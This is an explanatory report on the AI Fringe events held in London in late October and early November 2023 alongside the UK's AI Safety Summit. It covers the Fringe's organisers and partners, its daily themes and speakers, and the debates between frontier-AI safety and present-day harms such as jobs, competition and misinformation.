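# The AI Fringe 2023 programme: daily themes, sessions and speakers

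## What was the AI Fringe, and how was its week arranged?

The AI Fringe was a series of public talks, panels and workshops about artificial intelligence that ran in London and other parts of the UK from Monday 30 October to Friday 3 November 2023. Its main programme took place at the Knowledge Centre, the British Library's conference venue in London. Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy, organised the week with about two dozen partner organisations and planned it around the UK government's AI Safety Summit, which was held on the Wednesday and Thursday. In Britain, a "fringe" is a set of unofficial events around an arts festival or a party conference. The AI Fringe similarly had no part in the Summit's diplomacy, and it spent most of its time on subjects that the government had left out of the Summit.

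### The Summit at Bletchley Park

The invitation-only Summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War. Its subject, according to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023), was "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The government wanted to concentrate on two dangers: misuse, such as using a model to help mount a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to keep in line with human intentions. It accepted that AI could also spread misinformation, discriminate or automate jobs on a large scale, but held that other processes were already addressing those harms, including work at the OECD and the Council of Europe and its own white paper on AI regulation. It planned for around 100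 participants because it thought a two-day discussion had to be small and focused. DIGIT reported that Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the Summit, wrote on X of "very tough choices about invitations". About 150 representatives attended over the two days, according to the UK Government's policy paper on the outcome.

### The complaint about who was missing

On the day the Fringe opened, more than 100 signatories published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the Summit "a missed opportunity". Three bodies coordinated it: Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of 48 British unions; and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, announced the letter for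 Connected by Data and described who had signed. The list ran from union confederations such as the American AFL-CIO to Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and individual academics. (The announcement gives the figure once as 100 organisations and once as 100 organisations, experts and campaigners together, so the number of organisations alone may be smaller.)

The signatories objected to both the guest list and the agenda. They wrote that the "communities and workers most affected by AI" had been marginalised and that the involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited". They thought the government was speculating about remote catastrophes from systems built by the same corporations that now wanted to shape the rules. They pointed instead to present harms, such as a worker fired by an algorithm, a loan applicant profiled by postcode, and police forces using discredited software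 to predict crime. They argued that dealing with these harms first would lay the foundations for managing future risks, a position that someone worried about frontier AI could partly accept.

The letter's word, "marginalised", is milder and easier to defend than Computer Weekly's report that the government had "excluded" affected communities and workers. The government had done a good deal of consulting. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit: summary of pre-Summit engagement* (2023) describes 24 events before the Summit, including sessions with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade association techUK, and puts the number of people and organisations reached in the hundreds. But the government invited these views after it had published the Summit's five objectives, so the people consulted could comment on the agenda more easily than they could change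 it. Civil society was also represented at Bletchley Park. A representative of Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies, academics and campaigners together, chaired one of the roundtables. The nonprofit's *UK AI Safety Summit* praises the "remarkable civil society contingent" there, but regrets "who is not in the room".

### Goals, organiser and partners

The Fringe was not a protest against the Summit, although it is easy to read it that way after the letter. Its organisers set out three goals, which *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, the paper that partners published in early 2024, records as follows:

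- to gather what companies, academics and civil society groups think about making AI safe and beneficial;
- to provide a platform for all communities, including those historically underrepresented;
- to improve understanding of AI and its effects, so that organisations can make use of its benefits.

The second goal answers part of the letter's complaint. The third is about adoption, which a company selling AI could easily support. The partners also had different reasons for taking part. The civil society section of the Perspectives paper presents the Fringe partly as a way to bring more public and civil society voices into the debate. Faculty, a British AI company, called itself a "founding partner". Its cofounder Angie Ma, interviewed in Faculty's *The first AI Fringe* (2023), thought the Summit was right to focus on the most recent advances, the same scope that the open letter attacked.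 She saw the Fringe as a place for people who could not fit into a government meeting.

Milltown Partners ran the event. Gina Neff, who directed the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge and spoke at the Fringe, met the firm's chief executive there and calls it the company that organised the week in *AI Safety Summit Diary* (Neff, 2023). Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, thanked the firm by name when she opened the first day (*Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*). The Fringe was formally separate from the Summit but on friendly terms with the Summit's organisers.

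The partner page of the Perspectives paper links to 24 organisations, including Milltown. The paper does not group them by type, but most are easy to categorise.

| Kind of partner | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Companies | Accenture, Barclays Eagle Labs, Bureau Bureau, Clifford Chance, Faculty, Ginkgo Bioworks, Google DeepMind, Milltown Partners, Phoenix Court, Workday |
| Trade and standards bodies | BSI (the national standards body), Startup Coalition, techUK |
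| Academic bodies | Alan Turing Institute, British Academy, Responsible AI UK, Royal Academy of Engineering |
| Civil society | Ada Lovelace Institute, Center for Democracy & Technology, Colorintech, Institute for the Future of Work, Mozilla, Open Data Institute, Partnership on AI |

Companies and the bodies closest to them make up 13 of the 24 listed partners. Mozilla and the Open Data Institute, which both signed the open letter, were on the same partner list as Google DeepMind, one of the few companies then building frontier AI. Partnership on AI wrote of 25 organisations, and neither source explains the difference. The missing one might be Connected by Data, which helped to edit the Perspectives paper but has no link on the partner page, though this is a guess.

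It is unclear who paid for the week. The foreword and partner page of the Perspectives paper name no funder, and Faculty and Partnership on AI describe themselves as partners without mentioning money. None of these sources explains who chose the speakers either. Both omissions matter because a consultancy, which ordinarily works for clients, ran the event.

The partners' own people filled a fair number of places on stage. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest*, a newsletter from mid-November 2023, records keynotes by Anna Marie Wagner of Ginkgo Bioworks and Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, and a session on the last day with Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. Neff shared a panel with Abigail Gilbert of the Institute for the Future of Work. This would fit with partners proposing speakers for the sessions they cared about, but it does not show who made the final choice or whether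 organisations had to pay to become partners.

### The five days

Each day at the British Library had its own theme. The titles below come from Smith (2023), *AI Fringe – watch on demand*, published on the science news site AIhub three days after the event. The notes on content follow Connected by Data's newsletter.

| Date (2023) | Theme | Main content | Summit in session? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 30 October | Expanding the conversation: AI for everyone | AI and society, hype, inclusion, responsible research | No |
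| Tuesday 31 October | Expanding the conversation: Defining AI safety in practice | The meaning of AI safety, standards, evaluation of AI systems | No |
| Wednesday 1 November | Digging deeper: AI, biology, people, culture and climate | Creative industries, biotechnology, climate, public involvement, consumers and competition | **Yes, first day** |
| Thursday 2 November | Digging deeper: Work, safety, law and democracy | Jobs and skills, engineering responsible AI, elections, bias and law, open source | **Yes, second day** |
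| Friday 3 November | Looking ahead: What next for AI? | Responses to the Summit, verdict of the People's Panel on AI (11 members of the public who followed the week) | No |

The order was practical. The Fringe discussed what "AI safety" means on the Tuesday, before the government's guests met at Bletchley Park, and kept Friday for reactions to the Summit. Clifford, Bennett and Ibrahim could all come to the British Library that day after attending the Summit. The drawback was that anyone invited to both days at Bletchley Park would have had trouble attending the midweek sessions on work, elections and bias, which were close to the subjects that the letter's signatories most wanted the Summit's guests to hear about.

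The programme mixed keynotes, panels and fireside chats. A keynote is a prepared address by one speaker, and a panel is a discussion among several people, usually with a moderator. A fireside chat is an informal conversation on stage, most often between two people. For the Thursday, Connected by Data's newsletter lists six panels, two fireside chats and one keynote. These are minimum counts, because the newsletter includes only what its author could find on film or in transcript.

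Advance notices give some idea of the pace. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Fringe Day 4* (2023) lists Thursday's events as running from 08:30 to 16:30. OpenUK's *Striking the balance* (2023) lists a half-hour fireside chat on open-source AI with Peter Cihon of the software platform GitHub and Amanda Brock of OpenUK, an industry body for open technology. Panels could be larger. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which four British regulators coordinate their work on digital matters, planned a short talk by its chief executive, followed by a discussion with an official from each regulator (DRCF, 2023).

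People obtained places by registering. OpenUK marked its session as free and gave a registration link. Four days before the opening, Faculty invited readers to register and expected some to come in person and others to watch online. Registering was much easier than getting an invitation from the government, but the event was still held in central London during weekday working hours, which suits people whose employers will send them. The organisers of a separate meeting that week, the *AI and Society Forum*, also seem to have doubted whether the Fringe would reach widely enough. They released free tickets in batches for different groups so that those "under-represented in the other events around the AI Fringe and Safety Summit" could attend. None of these notices includes the number of seats at the British Library sessions or indicates whether the organisers turned anyone away.

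### The cyberattack on the British Library

The British Library, the Fringe's main venue, lost most of its computer systems two days before the event opened. The Library's *Learning lessons from the cyber-attack* (2024) dates the discovery to 07:35 on Saturday 28 October, when a member of the technology team could not access the network. A criminal gang had copied about 600 gigabytes of files and encrypted or destroyed many of the servers. It demanded a ransom, which the Library did not pay. The website went down, and research services suffered for months.

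The building stayed open because its security systems still worked, and the Library reports that its events went ahead with workarounds. Fine Books & Collections' *Cyber Attack Causing Major Outage at British Library* adds that the public wifi failed at first and then came back. The Library's review does not mention the Fringe by name. Connected by Data joked about the timing ("what a time to suffer a cyberattack") and listed sessions for all five days, and by 6 November Smith was directing readers to recordings from the whole week. Neither mentions a cancelled or moved session. The attack's most likely effect on the Fringe was some trouble with the wifi, though this is an inference from the Library's general condition.

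### Later events under the same name

According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Developing and Deploying AI* (2024), the Fringe returned to the Knowledge Centre for a half-day in June 2024 to mark the Seoul summit that followed Bletchley Park. In February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in France, an AI Fringe panel in Paris and a gathering at the British Library took place on the same day, according to techUK's *AI Safety Summit* (2025). Milltown Partners' *AI Fringe x techUK* is an invitation to a 2026 panel and drinks in London for a debrief on the India AI Impact Summit.

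## How did the first two days approach AI safety and inclusion?

Monday's sessions were mostly about who benefits from AI and who gets a say in it, and Tuesday's were about what "AI safety" should cover. The government published the full text of the opening speech. Written accounts of the other sessions are much shorter, and most come from people or organisations involved in the week.

### Donelan's opening speech

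The technology secretary, Donelan, argued that Britain could both promote AI and guard against its dangers. She began with its benefits. Brainomix, an Oxford company, was sharing information between NHS hospitals and had almost halved the time between patients' arrival at a hospital and their departure. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted the structures of 200 million proteins. The government was putting £100 million into a programme to find treatments for conditions such as dementia.

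Donelan then described three kinds of risk, drawn from reports on frontier AI by the government's Office for Science that had been published a week earlier: loss of control, misuse by "rogue actors", and harm to society. She said some of these were already hurting people, while nobody knew "if, how, or when" others would materialise. In response to that uncertainty, she argued that "the greatest risk of all is us doing nothing".

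This is a reasonable argument for acting early, but not for acting on any particular risk. Someone worried about unfair hiring software could use it too. The bodies Donelan described show the government's priorities more clearly. Its Frontier AI Taskforce was investigating the most advanced models, and a new AI Safety Institute would evaluate new models and look for better safety methods. The Taskforce had also recruited Rumman Chowdhury to lead work on societal impacts, and Donelan named deepfakes and global inequality among the Summit's concerns. Her list of risks was broader than the Summit's critics tended to acknowledge, although the bodies she described focused mostly on frontier AI. She called events like the Fringe "absolutely crucial" for making wider society heard, but did not explain how the government would use what it heard.

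### Hype and trust

After an introductory discussion on AI and society, John Thornhill, innovation editor of the Financial Times, hosted a panel called "Successfully navigating the AI hype cycle". A hype cycle is a period of inflated expectations about a technology, followed by disappointment. The panellists were Marc Warner, chief executive of Faculty; Shaheen Sayed, who ran the consultancy Accenture in the UK, Ireland and Africa; and Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford.

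Faculty's *AI safety and future of work* (2023) quotes all three panellists. Véliz thought transparency was both right and good for business, because consumers would increasingly demand it and the company that used AI in a completely trustworthy way would beat its competitors. Warner was optimistic about the technology but did not want to "rush in recklessly". Sayed called for business and government to work together on regulation. The quotations contain little about overselling, possibly because two of the panellists led companies that sell AI services and one of those companies chose the quotations.

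Véliz's prediction is most plausible where customers can go elsewhere, as when a shopper stops using a chatbot. But the open letter published the same day was about people who are not customers, such as a worker whose employer lets an algorithm decide on dismissals. Market pressure alone seems unlikely to make that algorithm transparent.

Warner had given a fuller account of safety in an interview that Faculty published before the event. He thought "narrow" applications, with a specific goal set in advance, were safer than open-ended ones. He gave the example of software that forecasts when hospital patients will go home, so that staff can free up beds. He also wanted people to set every system's goals and have final sign-off on its output. This is sensible advice for an organisation buying software, and it partly supports the government's focus on general-purpose models. However, the letter's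 examples were also narrow systems, such as software that profiles loan applicants by postcode, and these can still treat people unfairly.

### Who gets into the room

Harriet Harman, the Labour MP for Camberwell and Peckham, gave a keynote on "designing for the margins", according to Connected by Data. The phrase usually means designing first for the people a product is most likely to fail, rather than for an average user. Harman also joined a panel on how to stop AI from perpetuating privilege, with Adrian Joseph, a board member of the insurer Direct Line Group, and Linda Bonyo, founder of the Kenya-based Lawyers Hub.

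Neff, who was in the audience, was left thinking about what is lost when organisers close access to such conversations. Bonyo had described her journey to get into the UK to speak, then asked about the other 10,000 African lawyers who could not get a visa. That figure looks like a round number used for effect, not a count of refused applications, but her point doesn't depend on it. A free ticket to a London event is of little use to someone who cannot enter the country. Watching online only partly helps, because a viewer in Nairobi can hear the panel but cannot easily join it.

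Who attends can also affect the technology. In the AI Fringe's Perspectives paper, academics warned that a few dominant platforms might train AI on data that omits the knowledge and experience of other regions. They said AI urgently needed to work in languages besides English and in cultures outside the Global North, and suggested that networks of researchers build more varied datasets together.

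A session by Responsible AI UK addressed the same concern within the UK. King's College London's *AI Fringe hosts King's artificial intelligence experts* (2023) describes Responsible AI UK as an open network of researchers from the UK's four nations and many disciplines. Martha Lane Fox, an internet entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, hosted the discussion. The panellists were Sana Khareghani, professor of practice in AI at King's and a former head of the government's Office for AI; Gopal Ramchurn of Responsible AI UK; Matt Jones; and Chris Johnson, a pro vice-chancellor at Queen's University Belfast. They reported on consultations that the network had held around the country.

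Neff highlighted the finding that conversations about responsible AI could ignore the concerns of regional economies. Lane Fox described meetings in Doncaster, a city in South Yorkshire, that showed how unevenly prepared different places were to use AI responsibly. Neff does not give details, but a small employer might struggle, for example, if nobody on its staff could question a supplier's claims.

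Connected by Data also lists a Monday discussion of "uncomfortable truths and trade-offs" about inclusivity, and a keynote on responsible research by Ottoline Leyser, then chief executive of UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder. The list doesn't include Leyser's argument, and Neff had to leave for another meeting before Leyser spoke.

"Inclusion" had more than one meaning at the AI Fringe. In the industry section of its Perspectives paper, companies worried that leaving out underrepresented groups would slow those groups' adoption of AI and so increase inequality. They also asked for ways to involve the public in scrutiny. Civil society groups put far more weight on power, and wanted members of the public to help design, monitor and oversee AI systems, as patient panels do in drug development. Teaching everyone in a town to use a chatbot, for example, would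 go a long way towards the wider adoption companies wanted but would do little to give residents a say in how AI systems are built and run.

### What should "AI safety" cover?

Civil society groups had already discussed this question. *Connected Conversation* (Hollis, 2023) describes a closed meeting the week before the Summit about the Summit's framing and its definition of "safety". On Tuesday, Francine Bennett gave a main-stage keynote on the subject. She was interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society. According to a Chatham House introduction from the same period, she had previously worked at a biotech company that uses AI to find treatments for rare diseases.

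According to Smith's summary on AIhub, a panel on the same subject asked what the term means, what can be learned from existing safety regimes, and how those regimes earn trust by managing a broad range of risks, "not just the most extreme". The Ada Lovelace Institute later edited the civil society section of the AI Fringe's Perspectives paper, which contains a similar argument in more detail. That section combines the views of six organisations, so it is a guide to the position and not a record of Bennett's speech.

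The argument starts from the claim that many risks arise only when somebody uses a system in a particular place, such as a hospital, a government office or a social media platform. The same model could be harmless for drafting a birthday message but harmful for giving pension advice. In the academic section, Marion Oswald, a law professor at Northumbria University, pointed out that legitimate users can misuse AI if they do not understand it, whereas ministers had talked about misuse by rogue actors. A police officer who treats a statistical estimate as a fact may take action against someone without proper grounds, even if the model is working as its developer intended.

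The civil society groups wanted AI regulators to have funding and powers modelled on "safety-case-based" systems, citing transport and medical devices. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The company must make this case, and the regulator can reject it. In a blog post outside the Fringe, the Edinburgh Futures Institute made the stronger historical claim that people have not got ahead of a technology's risks in any safety-critical field "by throwing away all that we already knew".

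The groups concluded that a focus on frontier AI was too narrow because it would miss many systems that already affected people's lives, including less advanced ones. They also wanted legal duties, because they saw strong evidence that voluntary codes of the kind suggested at the Summit do not make companies put safety first.

The comparison with other industries is useful, but it supports both sides. A safety case depends on a stated use, and a general-purpose model has thousands of uses its developer never stated, which is a reason to examine such models separately, as the government proposed. Regulators of aircraft and medicines also learn a great deal from accidents, but if an AI failure could spread quickly or be impossible to reverse, there may be no chance to learn from the first one.

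### The case for starting with frontier models

Timing is the best reason for the Summit's focus. Donelan wanted safeguards in place before anyone knew which threats were real. Warner agreed. Faculty quotes him after the week as admiring a sensible conversation "before we are hitting the problem" and wishing the world had done the same with global warming. An international meeting also suited frontier models, because only a few companies were building them and people in many countries were using them, whereas a British regulator can deal with a British hospital's software. Neff, who led the strategy group of Responsible AI UK and recommended sessions on AI's present effects, still thought the Summit did important work in looking ahead for safety concerns at an international level.

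None of this means that action on present harms has to wait, and companies came close to saying so themselves. The industry section of the AI Fringe's Perspectives paper, which Faculty edited, criticises the debate for drifting towards exceptional future scenarios and away from AI's effects on daily life. It asks the government to prioritise public concerns about the present while also providing for existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Companies and campaigners were therefore not simply on opposing sides.

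Speakers used the word "safety" differently. Donelan treated it largely as something government experts could investigate in advanced models, with national security in mind. Companies tied it to trust between buyers and sellers, and wanted clear rules, human involvement in decisions with serious effects, and a right to redress. They also suggested treating "explainability" (whether a person can find out why a system gave a particular answer) as a matter of user experience. Civil society groups applied "safety" to the whole arrangement around a system, including who oversees it and how people can complain.

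Suppose a model passes every laboratory test and then gives a pensioner bad advice through a government website. A frontier safety researcher might still call the model safe. A company would worry that the public would stop trusting the service. Civil society groups would want to know why nobody had tested it with pensioners, and which regulator could fix the problem.

### Standards, evaluation and proof of origin

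Tuesday's other sessions covered more practical tools. The AI Standards Hub, which helps organisations take part in writing AI standards, arranged an hour-long panel at 11:30. Standards are agreed specifications for building, testing or managing something, and are usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. AI Standards Hub's *Standards for responsible AI (AI Fringe)* (2023) lists the speakers as Cristina Muresan of the University of Cambridge, Tim McGarr of the British Standards Institution, Adam Leon Smith of the company Dragonfly, Chanell Daniels (responsible AI manager at the innovation body Digital Catapult) and Hollie Hamblett of Consumers International.

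The panel discussed how standards could support responsible AI, including the safety of frontier models, and why that needs cooperation between countries and between different kinds of organisation. Hamblett's presence was important for cooperation between organisations because consumer groups, unlike companies, can seldom afford to pay staff to spend months on a standards committee. Companies and campaigners had similar views on whether standards should stay voluntary. In its industry section, the AI Fringe's Perspectives paper calls for proportionate regulation to enforce global standards. Its academic section has more specific suggestions, such as requiring makers of self-driving vehicles to share data from crash investigations.

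A panel and a fireside chat then covered the evaluation of AI, which means testing what a system can do and how it fails. Connected by Data lists both sessions by title only, but the dispute behind them is clear from other sources. Donelan had promised on Monday that the AI Safety Institute would evaluate new models. The civil society groups feared that it would look only at how models such as GPT-4 behave in the laboratory, and they wanted it to study products in real use. Researchers can repeat laboratory tests and run them before release. A field study can show what happens when a busy official relies on a system's answer, but only once the product is in use. An institute concerned with both dangerous capabilities and everyday mistakes would need to use both methods.

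Andy Parsons, who led Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative, gave a keynote on verifying content. The initiative promotes signed records that travel with an image or video and show its origin and edit history. These records help a news agency prove that a photograph is its own, but are less useful against forgers, who can leave them out. Fake content was one concern the different camps shared. Donelan had named deepfakes as an issue for the Summit, and academics in the AI Fringe's Perspectives paper warned that synthetic media would speed up the online abuse already pushing women out of public life.

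### Clegg, Shadbolt and Smith on why the conversation was needed

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former deputy prime minister, appeared on Tuesday afternoon in a fireside chat titled "why we need this conversation". Madhumita Murgia of the Financial Times was billed with him, according to *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2*, written the same day (Davies, 2023). Some remarks by Clegg reported in the press probably come from this session. *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* (Hogg, 2023) places them only at "an event in London", but the timing fits.

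Clegg compared the fears about AI to earlier "moral panics" about video games, radio and the bicycle. He thought critics had entered a "Dutch auction", trying to outdo one another with ever more outlandish dangers. He recalled that people had predicted ten years earlier that automation would leave no truck drivers by now, but the United States was instead short of them. He also warned against regulating too soon.

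The example of the truck drivers is a fair objection to confident timetables. It is weaker evidence that the danger is small, because a forecast can be too early and still turn out right, and a list of past panics leaves out the warnings that proved justified. Meta also had a commercial interest. It had released its Llama 2 model openly that July, and strict rules for powerful models could have made such releases harder. But commercial motives could also lead companies to favour strict rules. Hogg also quotes Andrew Ng, a cofounder of Google Brain, who suspected that many large companies would find it convenient not to have to compete with open models.

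Clegg and the open letter's signatories both complained about extreme scenarios, but the signatories wanted the government to act on systems already in use, while Clegg thought the alarm was producing premature calls for regulation.

Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist and cofounder of the Open Data Institute, discussed a similar question with Chloe Smith, a Conservative MP who had run Donelan's department for a few months earlier that year. They considered how AI safety could help people enjoy the technology's benefits, in a session moderated by Resham Kotecha, the institute's global head of policy. According to Neff, Shadbolt said of frontier models, "There is nothing at home in the circuits," and added that they would not become conscious. This has little bearing on the risks the government had listed, because a model without feelings could still help a criminal break into a computer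 network or pursue a goal its developers did not intend.

The discussion was more useful on everyday risk. The panellists described AI as a complex risk that could arise across public services rather than in one department, and Shadbolt concluded that schools should teach children a new kind of "digital civics".

Members of the People's Panel on AI heard both of these sessions on the panel's first day. The government's summary of its consultations had reported concern that public scepticism was holding back the adoption of AI. But Davies reported that the panel's discussions suggested people who learn more about particular technologies may come to trust some of them more and others less. Members asked whether AI could have common sense, and whether smart speakers should have different default settings for recordings. Davies thought that rules for such familiar devices could guide the regulation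 of frontier AI.

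## What did the last three days cover, from biology to the Summit's results?

From Wednesday to Friday, the main programme moved from general safety questions to particular uses of AI, such as writing film scripts, designing genes and hiring staff. It ended with reactions to the Summit.

### Wednesday: creative work, public involvement, biology and climate

Wednesday's sessions included a panel on AI and the creative industries and a fireside chat on using AI responsibly for "creatives and consumers". In *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3*, Davies (2023) reports that members of the People's Panel responded by questioning whether it was worth using AI to write scripts or make films more efficiently if people lost their jobs or had less room to be creative.

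The answer depends partly on who gets the savings, because a studio that drafts scripts with AI spends less but the writer loses the fee. The academic section of the AI Fringe's Perspectives paper cites three possible futures from the researchers De Cremer, Bianzino and Falk. In one, AI helps creative people work faster. In another, machines guided by a few established names crowd out other talented people. In the third, machine-made work is poor enough that customers pay extra for human work. All three could happen at once in different trades. For example, a composer of background music might lose most commissions while a well-known novelist charges more. Copyright affects all three futures, and it was the main subject of a separate partner event in the same building on Friday, according to Bergson's *Event Report*.

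A session on public involvement covered the case for permanent ways of consulting people about AI and the difficulties of setting them up. Jack Stilgoe, professor of science and technology studies at University College London, mentioned the People's Panel from the stage. Its members then asked, "Aren't we approaching this the wrong way around?" They thought the discussion should begin with what is good for society before turning to technology.

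The Perspectives paper describes a similar idea that Stilgoe had proposed, the "Weizenbaum test", named after the early chatbot developer Joseph Weizenbaum. Its questions are whether a technology is good, whether we need it, who will benefit, who will bear the costs and whether the technology is reversible. A council thinking of replacing its housing phone line with a chatbot could put these questions to its tenants. The last might be the hardest, because the council would struggle to go back once it had dismissed its phone staff.

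People will disagree about what is good, so the test also needs a way to choose whom to ask. At Bletchley Park that day, Marietje Schaake of Stanford University highlighted calls for AI advisory bodies to include citizens picked at random, as jurors are. Random selection reaches people who would never answer a government consultation, though governments need not follow their advice.

The biology sessions were a panel on AI in biotechnology and a keynote by Anna Marie Wagner, head of AI at Ginkgo Bioworks, which engineers cells for other organisations. Her keynote covered the history of DNA. In an interview published the next day, Tech Brew's *Coworking* (2023), she called DNA "just another language" and compared Ginkgo's work to programming.

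The comparison explains why AI developers were interested in biology. A language model learns patterns in large amounts of text and can then write new sentences. DNA is also a sequence, made of four chemical "letters", so a model trained on enough of it can propose new sequences. But scientists usually have to make and test a DNA sequence to find out whether it works, whereas anyone can judge whether a sentence makes sense by reading it. Making useful organisms easier to design might also help someone design harmful ones, and this kind of misuse was on the Summit's agenda. Ginkgo sold both biological engineering and biosecurity services, so it had a commercial interest in both the benefits and the risks.

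Members of the People's Panel found the fireside chat's examples of AI in climate action very limited, and one said "it doesn't really feel like we're using AI in the right ways". On Friday they still wanted a "meaningful focus on AI and climate", according to Davies (2023) in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*. The Perspectives paper raises a related concern, the energy that data centres use to train and run AI. Its academic contributors wanted accurate accounting of AI's carbon footprint and suggested standards that would require long-term impact assessments.

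### Bokkerink on consumers and competition

Marcus Bokkerink chaired the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition law and much of consumer law in the UK. In a keynote on Wednesday he argued that "AI could supercharge the harms to consumers and to competition in digital markets". Bhatti, in *CMA Chair Falls Into The Trap Of AI Fear-Mongering*, a critical reply published by the think tank the Center for Data Innovation, sets out his four examples:

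1. A travel site can rank hotels by the commission they pay instead of by what the customer wants. AI could make the results seem more personal, and therefore more trustworthy, even when they do not serve the customer.
2. Businesses can use AI to produce fake reviews.
3. Advertisers can use AI to target and manipulate people.
4. Foundation models, the large models that developers adapt for many purposes, "can get things wrong", but the chatbots that run on them "sound so convincing".

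Bokkerink connected these mistakes to competition. He thought a company with no serious rivals would have no incentive to reduce its model's error rate.

His remedies combined enforcement, stronger powers and new principles. *Consumers, Competition and Artificial Intelligence* (James, 2024) outlines the speech's headings, which covered the opportunities of digital markets, the CMA's existing work to protect consumers and competition, and how the CMA would strengthen that protection. The existing work included using AI to find fake reviews and hidden advertising on social media. The stronger powers were probably those in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, then before Parliament. The Bill would allow the CMA to fine companies for breaking consumer law without first going to court, and to set rules of conduct for the most powerful digital businesses.

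Bokkerink ended with the CMA's proposed principles for AI. The CMA had published seven for foundation models that September, covering competition and consumer protection, according to Burness Paull's *CMA proposes new competition and consumer principles for AI foundation models*. TechCentral's *UK competition regulator lays out AI principles* (2023) lists accountability, access and transparency among them. Accountability matters most for the convincing chatbot, because a customer who relies on a wrong answer needs to know which company is responsible. Transparency would help with the travel site. Access is more about competition, since a new company cannot challenge the leaders without data and computing power. But the principles were only proposals, and they would do little for customers until a regulator could enforce them.

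Bhatti objected that Bokkerink was presenting old risks as new. Dishonest sellers pushed high-commission products long before AI, and false news spread soon after the invention of the printing press. Manipulative advertising also predated AI, and subliminal advertising was already illegal in Britain. Bhatti also thought Bokkerink had played down the CMA's own use of AI to protect consumers, and worried that such speeches would hold back British innovation.

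The accusation does not fit the speech very well, because to "supercharge" a harm is to make an existing one worse, and Bokkerink discussed AI as part of a longer account of digital markets. Bhatti partly recognises this by also complaining that Bokkerink echoed common fears of AI making things worse. Their real disagreement is therefore about whether it does.

It plausibly does for fake reviews, because a restaurant that once had to pay people to write 100 reviews can now generate thousands for very little money. Bhatti points out that AI also helps regulators find them, but the reply includes no evidence that detection is keeping up.

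The evidence on misinformation is more awkward for Bhatti. In the reply, Bhatti cites 2022 research by Ofcom, the communications regulator, in which only 22 percent of adults and 11 percent of children correctly identified the signs of a genuine post. Bhatti also cites a 2018 MIT study which found that people were 70 percent more likely to retweet false news stories than true ones. Bhatti uses these figures to argue that AI is not the root of the problem. But people who have trouble recognising a genuine post may also have trouble noticing that a fluent chatbot is wrong. A chatbot's mistake also differs from a rumour, because a company's own product gives the false answer to someone who asked for help.

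Bhatti was right that foundation models were a competitive market in 2023, and named Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI as rivals. The five were not fully independent, however, because Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and Google had invested in Anthropic. Bhatti added that scientists want to improve their models anyway, and that even a monopolist would have to compete with well-trained human workers. Competition from human workers may matter to a law firm choosing between software and a junior lawyer, but it offers less protection to someone who uses a free chatbot because they cannot afford a lawyer.

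The best part of the reply is about remedies. Bhatti wanted every business that earns commission to disclose it, whether or not it uses AI. That seems right, because a customer steered towards a worse hotel is no better off if a person wrote the ranking. The CMA has since taken a similar approach to software agents that act for businesses. Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) reports CMA guidance that existing consumer law applies to these agents as it does to human staff. Existing law can therefore cover many AI harms, although the CMA evidently thought it needed to make this clear to businesses.

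### Thursday: jobs and skills

Thursday's programme began with the topic of work. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's advance listing puts the speakers from three sessions under one heading, but later accounts by Neff and Faculty make it possible to match the speakers to their sessions.

| Session | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Panel on the future of work | Anne-Marie Imafidon, chief executive of Stemettes; Abigail Gilbert, director of praxis at the Institute for the Future of Work; Wilson Wong, head of insight and futures at the CIPD; Rebecca Thomas, work lead at the Equality and Human Rights Commission; Gina Neff |
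| Fireside chat on the future of work | Chloe Smith, Conservative MP; Anna Thomas, director of the Institute for the Future of Work |
| Panel on the AI skills gap | Sam Hanes, director of performance at Faculty (host); Paul Dongha, head of data and AI ethics at Lloyds Banking Group; Philip Colligan, chief executive of the Raspberry Pi Foundation; Anne-Marie Imafidon |

Stemettes encourages girls and young women to work in science and technology, and the CIPD is the professional body for human resources. Before the event, Faculty also listed Trey Causey of the job site Indeed for the skills panel, but it did not mention Causey in its later account.

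The panel on the future of work discussed how AI would change the skills people need over the next decade. The speakers thought AI at work depends on social as well as technical infrastructure, and that some regions and employers were much more ready than others. Wong said people and companies were asking themselves, "Is all of this up to me?" Neff answered that without meaningful regulation, ordinary people and organisations would bear the risks of frontier models. A small accountancy firm, for example, can train its staff to check a chatbot's work, but it cannot inspect the model or make the developer fix it.

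The skills panel was more optimistic. Imafidon wanted people to stay open-minded about their future jobs and to think about which skills would suit a world that nobody yet fully understood. Dongha said he spent a lot of time reassuring Lloyds staff who worked with data that they were not about to lose their jobs. He called any deployment of AI a "co-pilot" that would make people more productive and more satisfied at work, and thought companies and government could control how it was introduced.

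Dongha's reassurance is easier to accept for the near future than for the long run. A co-pilot that lets four analysts do the work of five will be welcome if the bank has more work for them, but otherwise the bank may employ only four. Dongha was also talking about control by companies and government, while Wong's question came from people who have much less control. The analysts may have no say over which tools the bank buys or how it uses the time saved.

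The chat between Smith and Anna Thomas is harder to reconstruct. Neff met them backstage afterwards, and the three agreed that policymakers needed short, clear advice on these issues, particularly for the UK.

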